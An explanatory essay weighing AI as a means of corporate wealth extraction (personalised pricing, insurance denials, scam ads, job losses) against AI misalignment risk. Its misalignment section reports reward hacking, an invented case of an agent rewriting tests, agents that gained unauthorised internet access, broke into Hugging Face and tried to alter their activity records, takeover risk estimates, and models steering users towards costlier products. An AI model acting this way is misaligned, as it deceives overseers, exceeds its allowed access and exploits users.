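# AI as a tool for extracting wealth from the public, and AI as a threat of its own

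## What do the two views claim, and where do they disagree?

Most of the present argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns language models and the agents that companies build from them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. The patterns it learns let it answer questions, write computer code or hold a conversation. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps in a row towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model with tools such as a browser or a computer. If someone asks for cheap flights, a chatbot lists them, while an agent may buy a ticket with the person's credit card. The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior researchers at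 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies.

One view is that harm from AI comes mainly from people and companies who use it to take money and power from everyone else. The other is that advanced AI could do grave harm that nobody intended, by pursuing aims its makers did not give it. Commentators often present the two views as rivals, although they are partly about different questions.

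### The case against the owners

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the first view its best-known wording in 2021. As Olsen recounts in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the journalist Ezra Klein asked him whether people should fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental work. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same holds for most fears of technology. As a test, he asked how much anyone would fear AI if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care. The test works well for the fear of losing a job, since a generous state makes unemployment much less harmful. It works less well for the fear of losing control of a machine, since a generous state would find it no easier to stop an agent that its makers cannot stop.

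In 2017, Chiang likened Silicon Valley's companies to runaway machines. He went further in a 2023 New Yorker essay that compares AI to McKinsey, the consultancy that large companies hire for advice on cutting costs and other matters. In the passage that appears in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he addresses the second view by supposing that engineers build an AI that obeys people completely and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions. He argues that such software could still easily do as much harm as McKinsey has, because a company can instruct it to do things that make people's lives worse. In his view, it wouldn't help if a well-meaning developer sold an AI that offers only socially useful solutions, because most companies would buy a rival product that does more for their shareholders, just as they hire McKinsey over a gentler consultancy.

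Literary Hub's *The story of humans versus machines* makes a related argument. An AI system maximizes a measurable quantity, such as clicks on an advertisement, and somebody has to choose that quantity. In a capitalist society the choice usually falls to the owners of capital, because they control the data, computers, expertise and energy that AI requires.

One weakness in Chiang's market argument is that companies choose only among the products the law allows. In a 2023 column, Portside's *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, Klein observed that few airplanes crash and most food is free of contamination because states have imposed their societies' values on those markets. He therefore amended Chiang's claim to say that most fears about capitalism are fears about our inability to regulate it. He also included governments among the owners to worry about.

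The complaint is about extraction, which means taking wealth from others without creating matching value, and not about profit as such. Suppose a car repair is worth $100 to a customer and costs the garage $70 to provide, including a normal return for the owner. If the garage charges $70, the customer gains $30. Now suppose software infers from her data that she needs the car tomorrow and has nowhere else to go, so the garage charges $95. The repair is the same and the total gain is still $30, but $25 of it has moved from the customer to the garage. Economists call that $25 a rent, meaning income above what was needed to provide the product or service. Real cases are harder to judge. A wide margin does not by itself prove extraction, because a software company that charges far more than its running costs may be recovering the cost of years of research, some of which failed.

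### The case against the systems

To follow the second view, readers need to know roughly how training by reward, called reinforcement learning, works. The model attempts a task, and a person or a program scores the attempt. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. After many rounds, the model is much better at the task. But the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. If a model is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests, it is rewarded both for code that works and for code that merely fools the tests. Scoring well by fooling the tests is called reward hacking.

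Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out why this might matter on a far larger scale when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. His argument, as Christiano (2026) gives it in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, has two premises:

- AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research. Better systems would then build still better ones, and within six months of full automation the field could see more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes that the result would be superintelligence.
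- Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead agents to seek power and resources, undermine human control and cover their tracks, in pursuit of goals that merely went together with reward during training.

If both hold, and nobody finds a more reliable way of giving AI the right aims, Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence, in which case "most people could die". He put the risk at 4% over the following year and 15% over three years, and warned that these figures were personal judgements, not the output of a precise model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by mid-November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. The two estimates may not describe the same event, and a change of that size in ten weeks is a reason to take his warning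 about precision seriously.

Others agree with Christiano. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the same week that no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*.

Christiano describes misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as they intend to. Grey and Segerie stress in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that a misused system may work exactly as designed, and they count corporations among the possible misusers. Deliberately using AI to extract wealth from the public is therefore a kind of misuse, though it is often legal and more socially accepted than most misuse. Grey and Segerie place mass unemployment and the concentration of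 power in a separate category, systemic risks, which arise when many systems and institutions interact and no single actor wanted the outcome.

### Four cases

Most examples can be sorted by whether a person intended the harm and whether the AI acted as instructed. Here, a person counts as intending a harm if they chose the outcome that hurts someone, even if they would describe that outcome as revenue. The examples in the table are invented.

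| | The AI acts as instructed | The AI does not act as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intends the harm** | An online shop sets its pricing software to charge more to buyers who have no time to compare prices. | A debt collector tells an agent to frighten people into paying bills they do not owe, but to forge nothing. The agent sends them fake court orders. |
| **No person intends the harm** | A navigation app sends each driver down the quickest route, and a quiet street beside a school fills with traffic. | A programmer asks an agent to repair a faulty program and leave the tests alone. The agent rewrites the tests so that the fault no longer shows. |

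People who hold the first view are mostly thinking of the pricing software, and people who hold the second are thinking of something like the rewritten tests, at a much larger scale and with much higher stakes. We can infer almost nothing about the other cases from how common or how bad one case is. Both views could be true if companies use obedient systems to overcharge customers today and lose control of stronger ones later. They could also both be false, if competition and regulation pass the gains from AI on to the public and the systems stay controllable.

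It is also possible to accept one view and reject the other. The blogger SE Gyges accepts the first but not the second, arguing in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026) that AI pretty much does what people tell it to do and that anyone can unplug it, but that the companies are reasonably dangerous. Someone else could trust markets and the companies' motives but still doubt their engineering.

The two columns are also connected in a way that matters to both camps. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complains that the companies cannot control even today's systems. He adds that if they did learn to control superintelligence, they would have created the most intense concentration of power in history, since the machines would obey a tiny handful of people. On his account, solving misalignment would move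 the danger from the right-hand column to the left. Kokotajlo thus reaches Chiang's point about the obedient AI from the opposite direction.

### Three disputes

Much of the dispute comes from treating three disagreements as one: what harm AI has done so far, what worst harm it could do, and what deserves attention first.

Supporters of the first view can point to a longer record of harm to date. They use market data, official investigations and court files, which document past events that the accused had a chance to contest. Scientific American's *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, for example, opens with a lawsuit over the private browsing mode of Google's Chrome browser. Google was still collecting data from people who used that mode, and it agreed to destroy what it had gathered. Such evidence is solid on what companies did but weaker on the part AI played, since companies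 harvested personal data long before language models existed.

Supporters of the second view rely more on theory and on laboratory tests, in which researchers watch how a model behaves in an artificial situation, but they can also point to a few real incidents. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. Gyges blames poor supervision, and sees the lack of another big incident since then as a sign that companies now watch their systems. Supervision may well have been the easiest remedy, but the agents needed it because they did things nobody had asked for, as supporters of the second view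 predict.

Past cases cannot settle the dispute over the worst future harm, because the second view concerns systems that do not exist yet. The answer depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. Chiang doubted this in a 2021 essay, arguing that an "intelligence explosion" looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. Chan and colleagues reduce part of the question to one number, *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the automated workforce. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and there were no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

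The "no other bottleneck" condition is hard to meet, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Full automation is also some way off. But the trend since Chiang wrote has gone against his view. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

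The first view has its own worst case, so a person who shares Chiang's doubts may still expect serious harm from AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the biggest danger is the capture and centralised control of AI, because all the information people receive will come through it. Chan and colleagues list both loss of control and the erosion of checks on power as possible results of the same acceleration.

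How much attention each threat deserves depends partly on values, so forecasts alone cannot settle it. Some sceptics argue that doomsday scenarios distract from present harms and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies; a few treat the warnings as marketing. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues for focusing on more ordinary questions, such as who approves a system and who answers for its failures, because AI "needs no ambitions of its own to cause major harm". The usual reply is that there would be no chance to try again after extinction. Grey and Segerie note that this leads some researchers to place preventing unlikely but irreversible disasters alongside work on current harms.

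Both views give reason to worry about irreversible harm. Klein warned that if governments wait too long, the winners of the AI boom will have the money and the users to resist any real regulation, which is a reason to act quickly on the first danger too. The two causes also do not always compete for supporters. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a text about keeping humans in charge of AI, and so did ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against the race to superintelligence.

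## Is AI being used to take more money from customers?

A company can take more money from customers without giving them anything extra. It can charge more to those who will put up with it, refuse a service customers have already paid for, or accept money from someone who wants to mislead them. Investigators have found examples of each, but AI's part varies a lot. Personalised pricing, also called surveillance pricing, gets most of the attention. It means using data about a buyer to set that buyer's price.

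### A worked example

Suppose a shop sells phone cases that cost it $2 each. Ana would pay up to $10 for one, Ben up to $7 and Cara up to $4. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $7, when Ana and Ben both buy and it makes $10 in total. It would make $8 if it charged $10, because only Ana would buy, and $6 if it charged $4, when all three would. At $7, Ana pays $3 less than her limit, Ben pays exactly his limit, and Cara goes without.

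If software works out each person's limit and charges exactly that, the shop's profit rises from $10 to $15. Of the extra $5, $3 is a transfer from Ana, who gets the same case as before. The other $2 is new value, because Cara now has a case worth $2 more to her than it cost to make. The shop keeps that $2 as well, because she pays the most she was willing to pay.

The shop could also use its data more gently. It could leave the price at $7 and send Cara a coupon for $4 off.

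| | Ana, Ben and Cara pay | Shop's profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | $7, $7, nothing (Cara does not buy) | $10 | $3 | $13 |
| Fully personal prices | $10, $7, $4 | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| One price, with a coupon for Cara | $7, $7, $3 | $11 | $4 | $15 |

The coupon creates all the new value and takes nothing from Ana. But the shop also chooses its list price. If it marks the case at $10, then gives Ben $3 off and Cara $6 off, it can call every personal price a discount and still take the full $15.

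No real shop knows exactly how much each customer would pay, and most have competitors. If another shop sells the case for $7, Ana can go there. So personalised pricing works best for sellers that have some market power or whose customers do not compare prices. Tacit collusion, in which several sellers keep prices high without an agreement, is a separate problem.

### When do poorer buyers gain?

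Cara benefits from a coupon if the software correctly estimates that she cannot pay much. But the most a person will pay also depends on how urgently they need something and where else they can buy it. A poor person without a car may accept a high price at the only shop within walking distance. Personal prices therefore help poorer buyers only where a low maximum mostly reflects a low income.

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, reports a test of personal prices at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website. ZipRecruiter charged new customers randomly chosen prices, and the economists trained software on the responses and used it to set a price for each customer. Personal prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers benefited, but the rest lost more in total than those customers gained.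 ZipRecruiter's customers are employers, so the result is weak evidence about poor households.

Competition can change the outcome. In a theoretical study, *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (2024), Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou found that personal prices can benefit consumers when most potential buyers already buy from someone. Sellers then have to compete for each customer, and a seller that knows who is about to leave will offer that person a lower price. If many people are priced out of the market, as Cara was, sellers tend to gain at consumers' expense. In *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (2026), Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, told the US Senate about another of their results. Unequal access to data can let the better-informed sellers divide up the market and raise their profits, and consumers can then do worse than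 if every seller had the data or none did.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, reviewed this research in August 2026. *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) concludes that personal prices probably raise profits, and that some consumers gain while others lose. The FTC adds that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. The phone case example suggests this is because a shop that can only guess Cara's limit has to leave a margin below it, while a shop that knows her limit can charge her the full $4.

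### The Instacart investigation

The best-known investigation concerned Instacart, an American company that delivers groceries from other companies' stores. In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the nonprofit Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union recruited 437 shoppers. In five tests, volunteers filled online baskets with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time, then sent in screenshots of the prices. The tests covered three Safeway and two Target stores in four cities. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) is based on only 193 of the submissions, because many were incomplete or showed the wrong product.

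They found more than one price for 74% of the items. Where prices differed, the gap between the lowest and the highest averaged 13% and reached 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., the same dozen eggs cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.79. Whole baskets differed by only about 7%, partly because a shopper charged more for one item could be charged less for another.

The researchers estimated that this could cost a household about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what four adults spend on groceries in a year. A household would lose that much only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and was always in the group charged the higher prices. If Instacart assigns prices at random, most households would get some of the low prices too, and the expected loss would be smaller.

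The investigators found no evidence that personal data was used to set prices. Price differences by shoppers' age, race, gender, income or earlier use of Instacart were small and not statistically significant. A sample of 193 people across five stores could miss a small effect, but the result fits Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random, without personal or demographic data. Instacart also said that only 10 retailers took part, and that food brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to choose discounts.

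Random price tests can lead to higher prices even when they use no information about individual shoppers. A shop could learn from such tests that $7 is its best price for a phone case. In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, whose AI software runs these tests to show retailers how customers respond to different prices. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a grocery store's sales by 1% to 3% and its extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Stores tested prices long before AI, as Instacart pointed out, but an online platform can test far more products at once without shoppers noticing.

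Instacart stopped the price tests on 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the findings came out. It had offered them since 2023 and would not say how many customers they affected, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Retailers and brands can still test discounts on the platform, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. New York's attorney general then asked the company for details of its pricing and complained that customers had to click on fine print to find its disclosures. A few days before it stopped the tests, Instacart had also agreed to refund customers $60 million in a separate settlement over delivery fees and subscriptions.

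### What do regulators know?

The FTC had already demanded documents from companies that sell pricing tools and advice. Its staff published early findings in January 2025. FTC (2025) draws on documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, the consultancy to which Chiang compared AI. The staff describe tools that set prices, sort customers into groups or change the order in which products appear. For example, if a parent orders infant formula by express delivery, a shop could infer that the parent is in a hurry and show them the more expensive baby thermometers first.

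The staff invented that example to explain what the tools can do. They did not report any shop doing it, and some of the six companies denied that their tools set individual prices. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, objected to publishing the findings before the staff knew how the tools affected prices. Under his leadership the FTC has gone further, saying the study "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions", according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*.

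The policy the FTC proposed in August 2026 would treat it as probably illegal to hide that a price is personalised where customers expect everyone to pay the same. A seller would have to disclose that the price is personalised, what it is based on and what kinds of data went into it. The FTC gives the example of a grocery chain that charges more for milk because its data show several children in the home. The policy would not ban personalised pricing, which the agency says it has no general power to do. The FTC also concedes that the present extent of the practice is "not well understood".

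In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and, for some of them, gig workers' pay: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. They have 45 days to answer, and the FTC can go to court if they refuse. Several have denied the practice. Delta said it has never used, tested or planned individual fares based on personal data, and Walmart's chief executive said the retailer does not use income, shopping history or willingness to pay to set prices (Los Angeles Times, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal*, 2026).

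Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies use AI to charge customers more, as ride-hailing shows. Consumer Reports compared Uber and Lyft fares on 30 routes in 2026, with customers checking the same ride within minutes of one another. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *FTC probes data-driven pricing*. Both companies say they use personal data for discounts and promotions but not for base fares. The distinction matters little to passengers, since someone who gets no discount pays more for the same ride than someone who does.

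The clearest cases needed hardly any AI. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a California lawsuit over its app, which allegedly showed higher prices to customers once they reached the store, something a simple location rule can do. Hepner reports gaps of as much as $100. Lindsay Owens, who runs Groundwork Collaborative, lists other examples in her Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of Dr. Lindsay Owens, Ph.D* (2026), such as Tinder charging more to people over 30. But she also points out that buyers and sellers haggled over individual prices for thousands of years, and that fixed price tags date only from the nineteenth century. AI makes it cheaper to guess one person's limit from thousands of small clues. There is still little public evidence that large retailers already do this to raise individual prices.

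### The state bans

State and city lawmakers have acted without waiting for that evidence. In July 2026, New Jersey banned personalised pricing of groceries and other household essentials and put a one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels, which let stores change prices instantly, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes the laws in two other states. Since October 2026, Maryland has barred large food stores and food delivery services from using personal data to raise the price of most groceries for an individual shopper. Connecticut's ban will cover retailers and delivery services from July 2027, and many other online sellers there will have to tell customers when personal data has raised a price.

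New York has required a notice on personalized prices since November 2025. Its legislature passed a full ban on them in June 2026, but the governor had not signed it as of late November. California's legislature passed one too, but *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) does not list California among the states with bans. Seattle and New York City have also passed bans.

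Most of these laws try to stop the shop from charging Ana $10 but still let it send Cara a coupon. New York City's law shows how awkward that is to draft. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), a business may give discounts to groups that customers say they belong to, such as veterans or seniors, but not to groups it infers. It may also reward a customer's past purchases from it if it does not combine that history with other personal data. These rules limit profiling, but they also stop a shop from guessing that Cara is short of money and offering her a lower price. Business groups in California made a similar complaint, and supporters there answered that companies can still offer discounts if they explain who qualifies, according to KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026).

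Inflated list prices are harder to deal with. In the Instacart tests, every shopper at a Seattle Safeway paid $3.99 for the same crackers, but the "original" price on the screen ranged from $5.93 to $6.69. Hepner describes lawsuits filed in 2026 that accuse Nike, Macy's and other retailers of inventing the higher prices they claim to discount. A ban that exempts discounts will do little for Ana unless someone also checks whether the original prices are real.

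### Insurers that refuse care

Health insurers are paid in advance, so they can gain by refusing to cover treatment. Much of the evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, a scheme in which the US government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each person they cover, most of them over 65. *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines requests for care in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, refused 10.9% of such requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its decisions. The timing suggests that automation contributed to the rise, but managers could also have tightened the rules that staff apply.

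The best-known tool is nH Predict, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with millions of earlier patients. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Managers who enforce a forecast this strictly turn it into a limit on care, however ill the patient is.

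Families of patients who died have sued UnitedHealth, alleging that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appeal are overturned. Very few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to, so this figure is not an error rate for all refusals. In February 2025 a federal judge threw out most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promise decisions by clinical staff or doctors. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not decide coverage, and that the Senate investigators misrepresented its practices.

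Another case involved much simpler software. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system checked each test against a list of those the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna said the system was ordinary sorting technology that helped it pay doctors faster, and that patients had already received the care. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to go ahead.

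Insurers denied care long before they had prediction software, and the fixed payment they receive gives them a reason to refuse care whether or not they use the software. Automation makes each refusal cheaper for the insurer, but appealing takes a sick person as much effort as before.

### Income from scam advertising

Online platforms can also profit from frauds that other people commit. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another document, it estimated that users saw 15 billion advertisements a day that showed clear signs of fraud. Meta called the 10% figure rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate advertisements, but did not give Reuters a corrected one. It also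 said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta uses AI both to detect fraud and to choose who sees each advertisement. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. When the software was less certain, Meta charged suspected advertisers higher rates, which was meant to discourage them but also brought in more money from those who stayed. People chose that threshold, and they could have chosen a lower one, though Meta would have lost some revenue and wrongly banned some businesses. The harm from targeting is closer to a side effect. Because the software shows people more of what they click on, someone who clicked on one scam was likely to see more of them.

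In December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly profited from scams. Meta denies this. Publishers made money from fraud long before AI, as when nineteenth-century newspapers carried advertisements for fake cures. AI lets fraudsters reach the people most likely to fall for their scams, but it also gives the platform a much better chance of catching them than any newspaper had.

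### Shopping assistants with two masters

An AI assistant could be very useful to shoppers if it acts in their interest, because it can compare hundreds of offers in the time a person takes to read one. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It promised to label them and said they would not influence the answers.

Owens describes an April 2026 study in which researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton tested how language models behave when an operator's commercial interests conflict with a user's. The models consistently favoured the company, steering people towards more expensive products and even payday loans. Because this was a test, it does not show that OpenAI has broken its promise, but it does suggest that the models would help a less scrupulous company do this to its users.

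Retailers have their own assistants too. Half of the people who use Walmart's app use its assistant, Sparky, and they spend about 35% more than those who don't, according to company figures cited by Owens. Sparky's users may have been planning to buy more anyway, so Sparky itself might raise spending by much less than 35%. Google, which lets people buy products inside its search engine and its assistant Gemini, says it bars merchants from showing higher prices there than on their own websites. Owens doubts that shoppers can rely on this, because Google's paying customers are the merchants.

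Of these practices, biased advice from an assistant depends most on AI. Brands have long paid supermarkets for the best shelves, and search engines sell the top places on the page, but customers can still look at the other options. Someone who asks an assistant to choose may never see the alternatives, and may have told it why the purchase is urgent. A human broker has to act in the client's interest and disclose any conflict of interest. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft law that, according to Owens, would hold AI agents to the same standard.

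## Does AI move income from workers and households to the owners of AI?

Most households get far more of their income from work than from shares, so AI could cost them more by lowering their pay than by raising prices. Whether it does depends on which work AI takes over, what the displaced workers do next and how much AI suppliers can charge.

### When a machine takes over a task

Many economists start from the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In it, production is a list of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's share of income. It also makes production cheaper, so firms may sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. New tasks that people do better than machines may also appear, as web design did in the 1990s. These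 always raise labour's share of income and the demand for workers.

Suppose a translation agency charges customers $10 a page and pays all of it to a translator. Then software appears that can translate a page for $9. If the agency switches and keeps its price, it gains $1 a page and the translator loses $10. The other $9 goes to whoever supplies the software, the chips and the electricity.

If rival agencies buy the same software, competition pushes the price down to $9, and the $1 saving goes to customers. The translator is no better off. New work does help the translator, such as checking machine translations of medical leaflets that nobody could afford to translate before.

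| | Agency | Customers | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price stays at $10, and the translator finds no other work | Gains $1 | No change | Loses $10 |
| The price falls to $9, and the translator finds no other work | No change | Gain $1 | Loses $10 |
| The price falls to $9, and a new task pays the translator $8 in the same time | No change | Gain $1 | Loses $2 |
| The price falls to $9, and a new task pays the translator $12 in the same time | No change | Gain $1 | Gains $2 |

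If the software really costs $9 a page to supply, people as a whole gain only when the translator's next job pays more than $9. So a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker can do more harm than one that is much cheaper. The translator loses the same $10 either way, but software that cost 50 cents a page would save customers $9.50. They would probably order many more pages and have money left to spend on other things, which would create work elsewhere.

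The $9 may also be well above what the software costs to run. If it costs $2 a page and the supplier can charge $9 because nobody else sells anything as good, $7 a page of the translator's old income has become the supplier's margin. Some of that margin pays for past research, and the rest is economic rent.

Lost wages alone are not extraction, since a customer who switches to a cheaper product takes nothing that belonged to the old supplier. But a translator who loses work to AI still has bills to pay, and new tasks do not always appear soon enough to replace the lost income. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of US employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement of workers by automation (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

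### Job losses so far

US employers announced 208,000 layoffs that they attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). By comparison, US employers laid off or dismissed 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

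The count could be too low, because it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that firms do not refill when someone leaves. It could also be too high, because executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call AI washing. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI's capabilities did not rise and fall like that, so the monthly figures probably reflect a few large announcements and how employers choose to explain their cuts.

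Goldman Sachs also used a statistical model to estimate AI's net drag on employment in the affected industries, which was about 11,000 jobs a month in June, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026). However, the bank estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its usual trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they do little for former call centre workers. Goldman Sachs found that US call centre employment was 39% below trend, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026).

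The same article summarises a 2026 survey of more than 8,000 employers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the past year, 11% of firms that use AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of firms that do not. Of the AI-using firms that had cut staff, only 9% said AI played an important part. Another 39% of AI-using firms had added staff, but this may be because growing firms are more likely to buy new technology.

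The largest estimate of the damage is 1.5 million US white-collar jobs that were never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the report behind it, by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present. On that path the US would have about 33.4 million such jobs, but it has 31.9 million. They conclude that employers are mostly holding back on hiring rather than laying people off.

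This method measures a gap without identifying its cause. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring spree during the pandemic. The gap would also be smaller if white-collar work had been due to slow down anyway. It is more telling that white-collar employment has actually fallen, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. RAISE US takes money from Amazon, which is automating much of its own work, though only philanthropies pay for its research arm, according to SAN's *Can Big Tech’s biggest AI disruptors ease the disruption?*

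### Is AI keeping young people out of work?

If firms are hiring less because of AI, people looking for their first job should suffer most. The best-known evidence that they do comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million of the employees in its records each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

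Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore ended up with about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment for all ages grew by 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% in the whole sample, so the economists see no sign of mass displacement.

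Two details point towards AI as the cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap was also 15% in the data up to July 2025 and has kept widening since. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, some of it began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records.

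One rival explanation is interest rates. The US central bank began raising them sharply in March 2022, and many exposed jobs are in industries such as technology and finance that suffer when borrowing becomes expensive. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate each occupation's unemployment risk. The risk in exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. Once they allowed for interest rates, the release of ChatGPT explained almost nothing more.

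Graduates who never found a job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits, so claims data miss them. Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles for this reason. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to start in jobs exposed to AI, and that gap also opened before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that something other than AI started the decline, but weaker evidence about what has kept it going, because the LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024 and the claims data in October 2025. In the payroll data, the gap kept growing until June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

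The other explanation is working from home, which makes it harder to supervise beginners and harder for them to learn from colleagues. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely ones that people can do from home, so a study of AI alone may pick up the effect of remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI or to remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When the paper included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI often became too small to distinguish from zero.

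Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their gap survives when they account for remote work. The two studies measure different things, the number of young people in work and the junior share of new hires, but their conclusions about how much to blame on AI still conflict. Later data should help separate the two causes, because remote work changed most in 2020 and 2021, while AI has improved a great deal since. A gap that keeps widening is therefore more likely to come from AI, unless employers took years to notice the problems of training people remotely.

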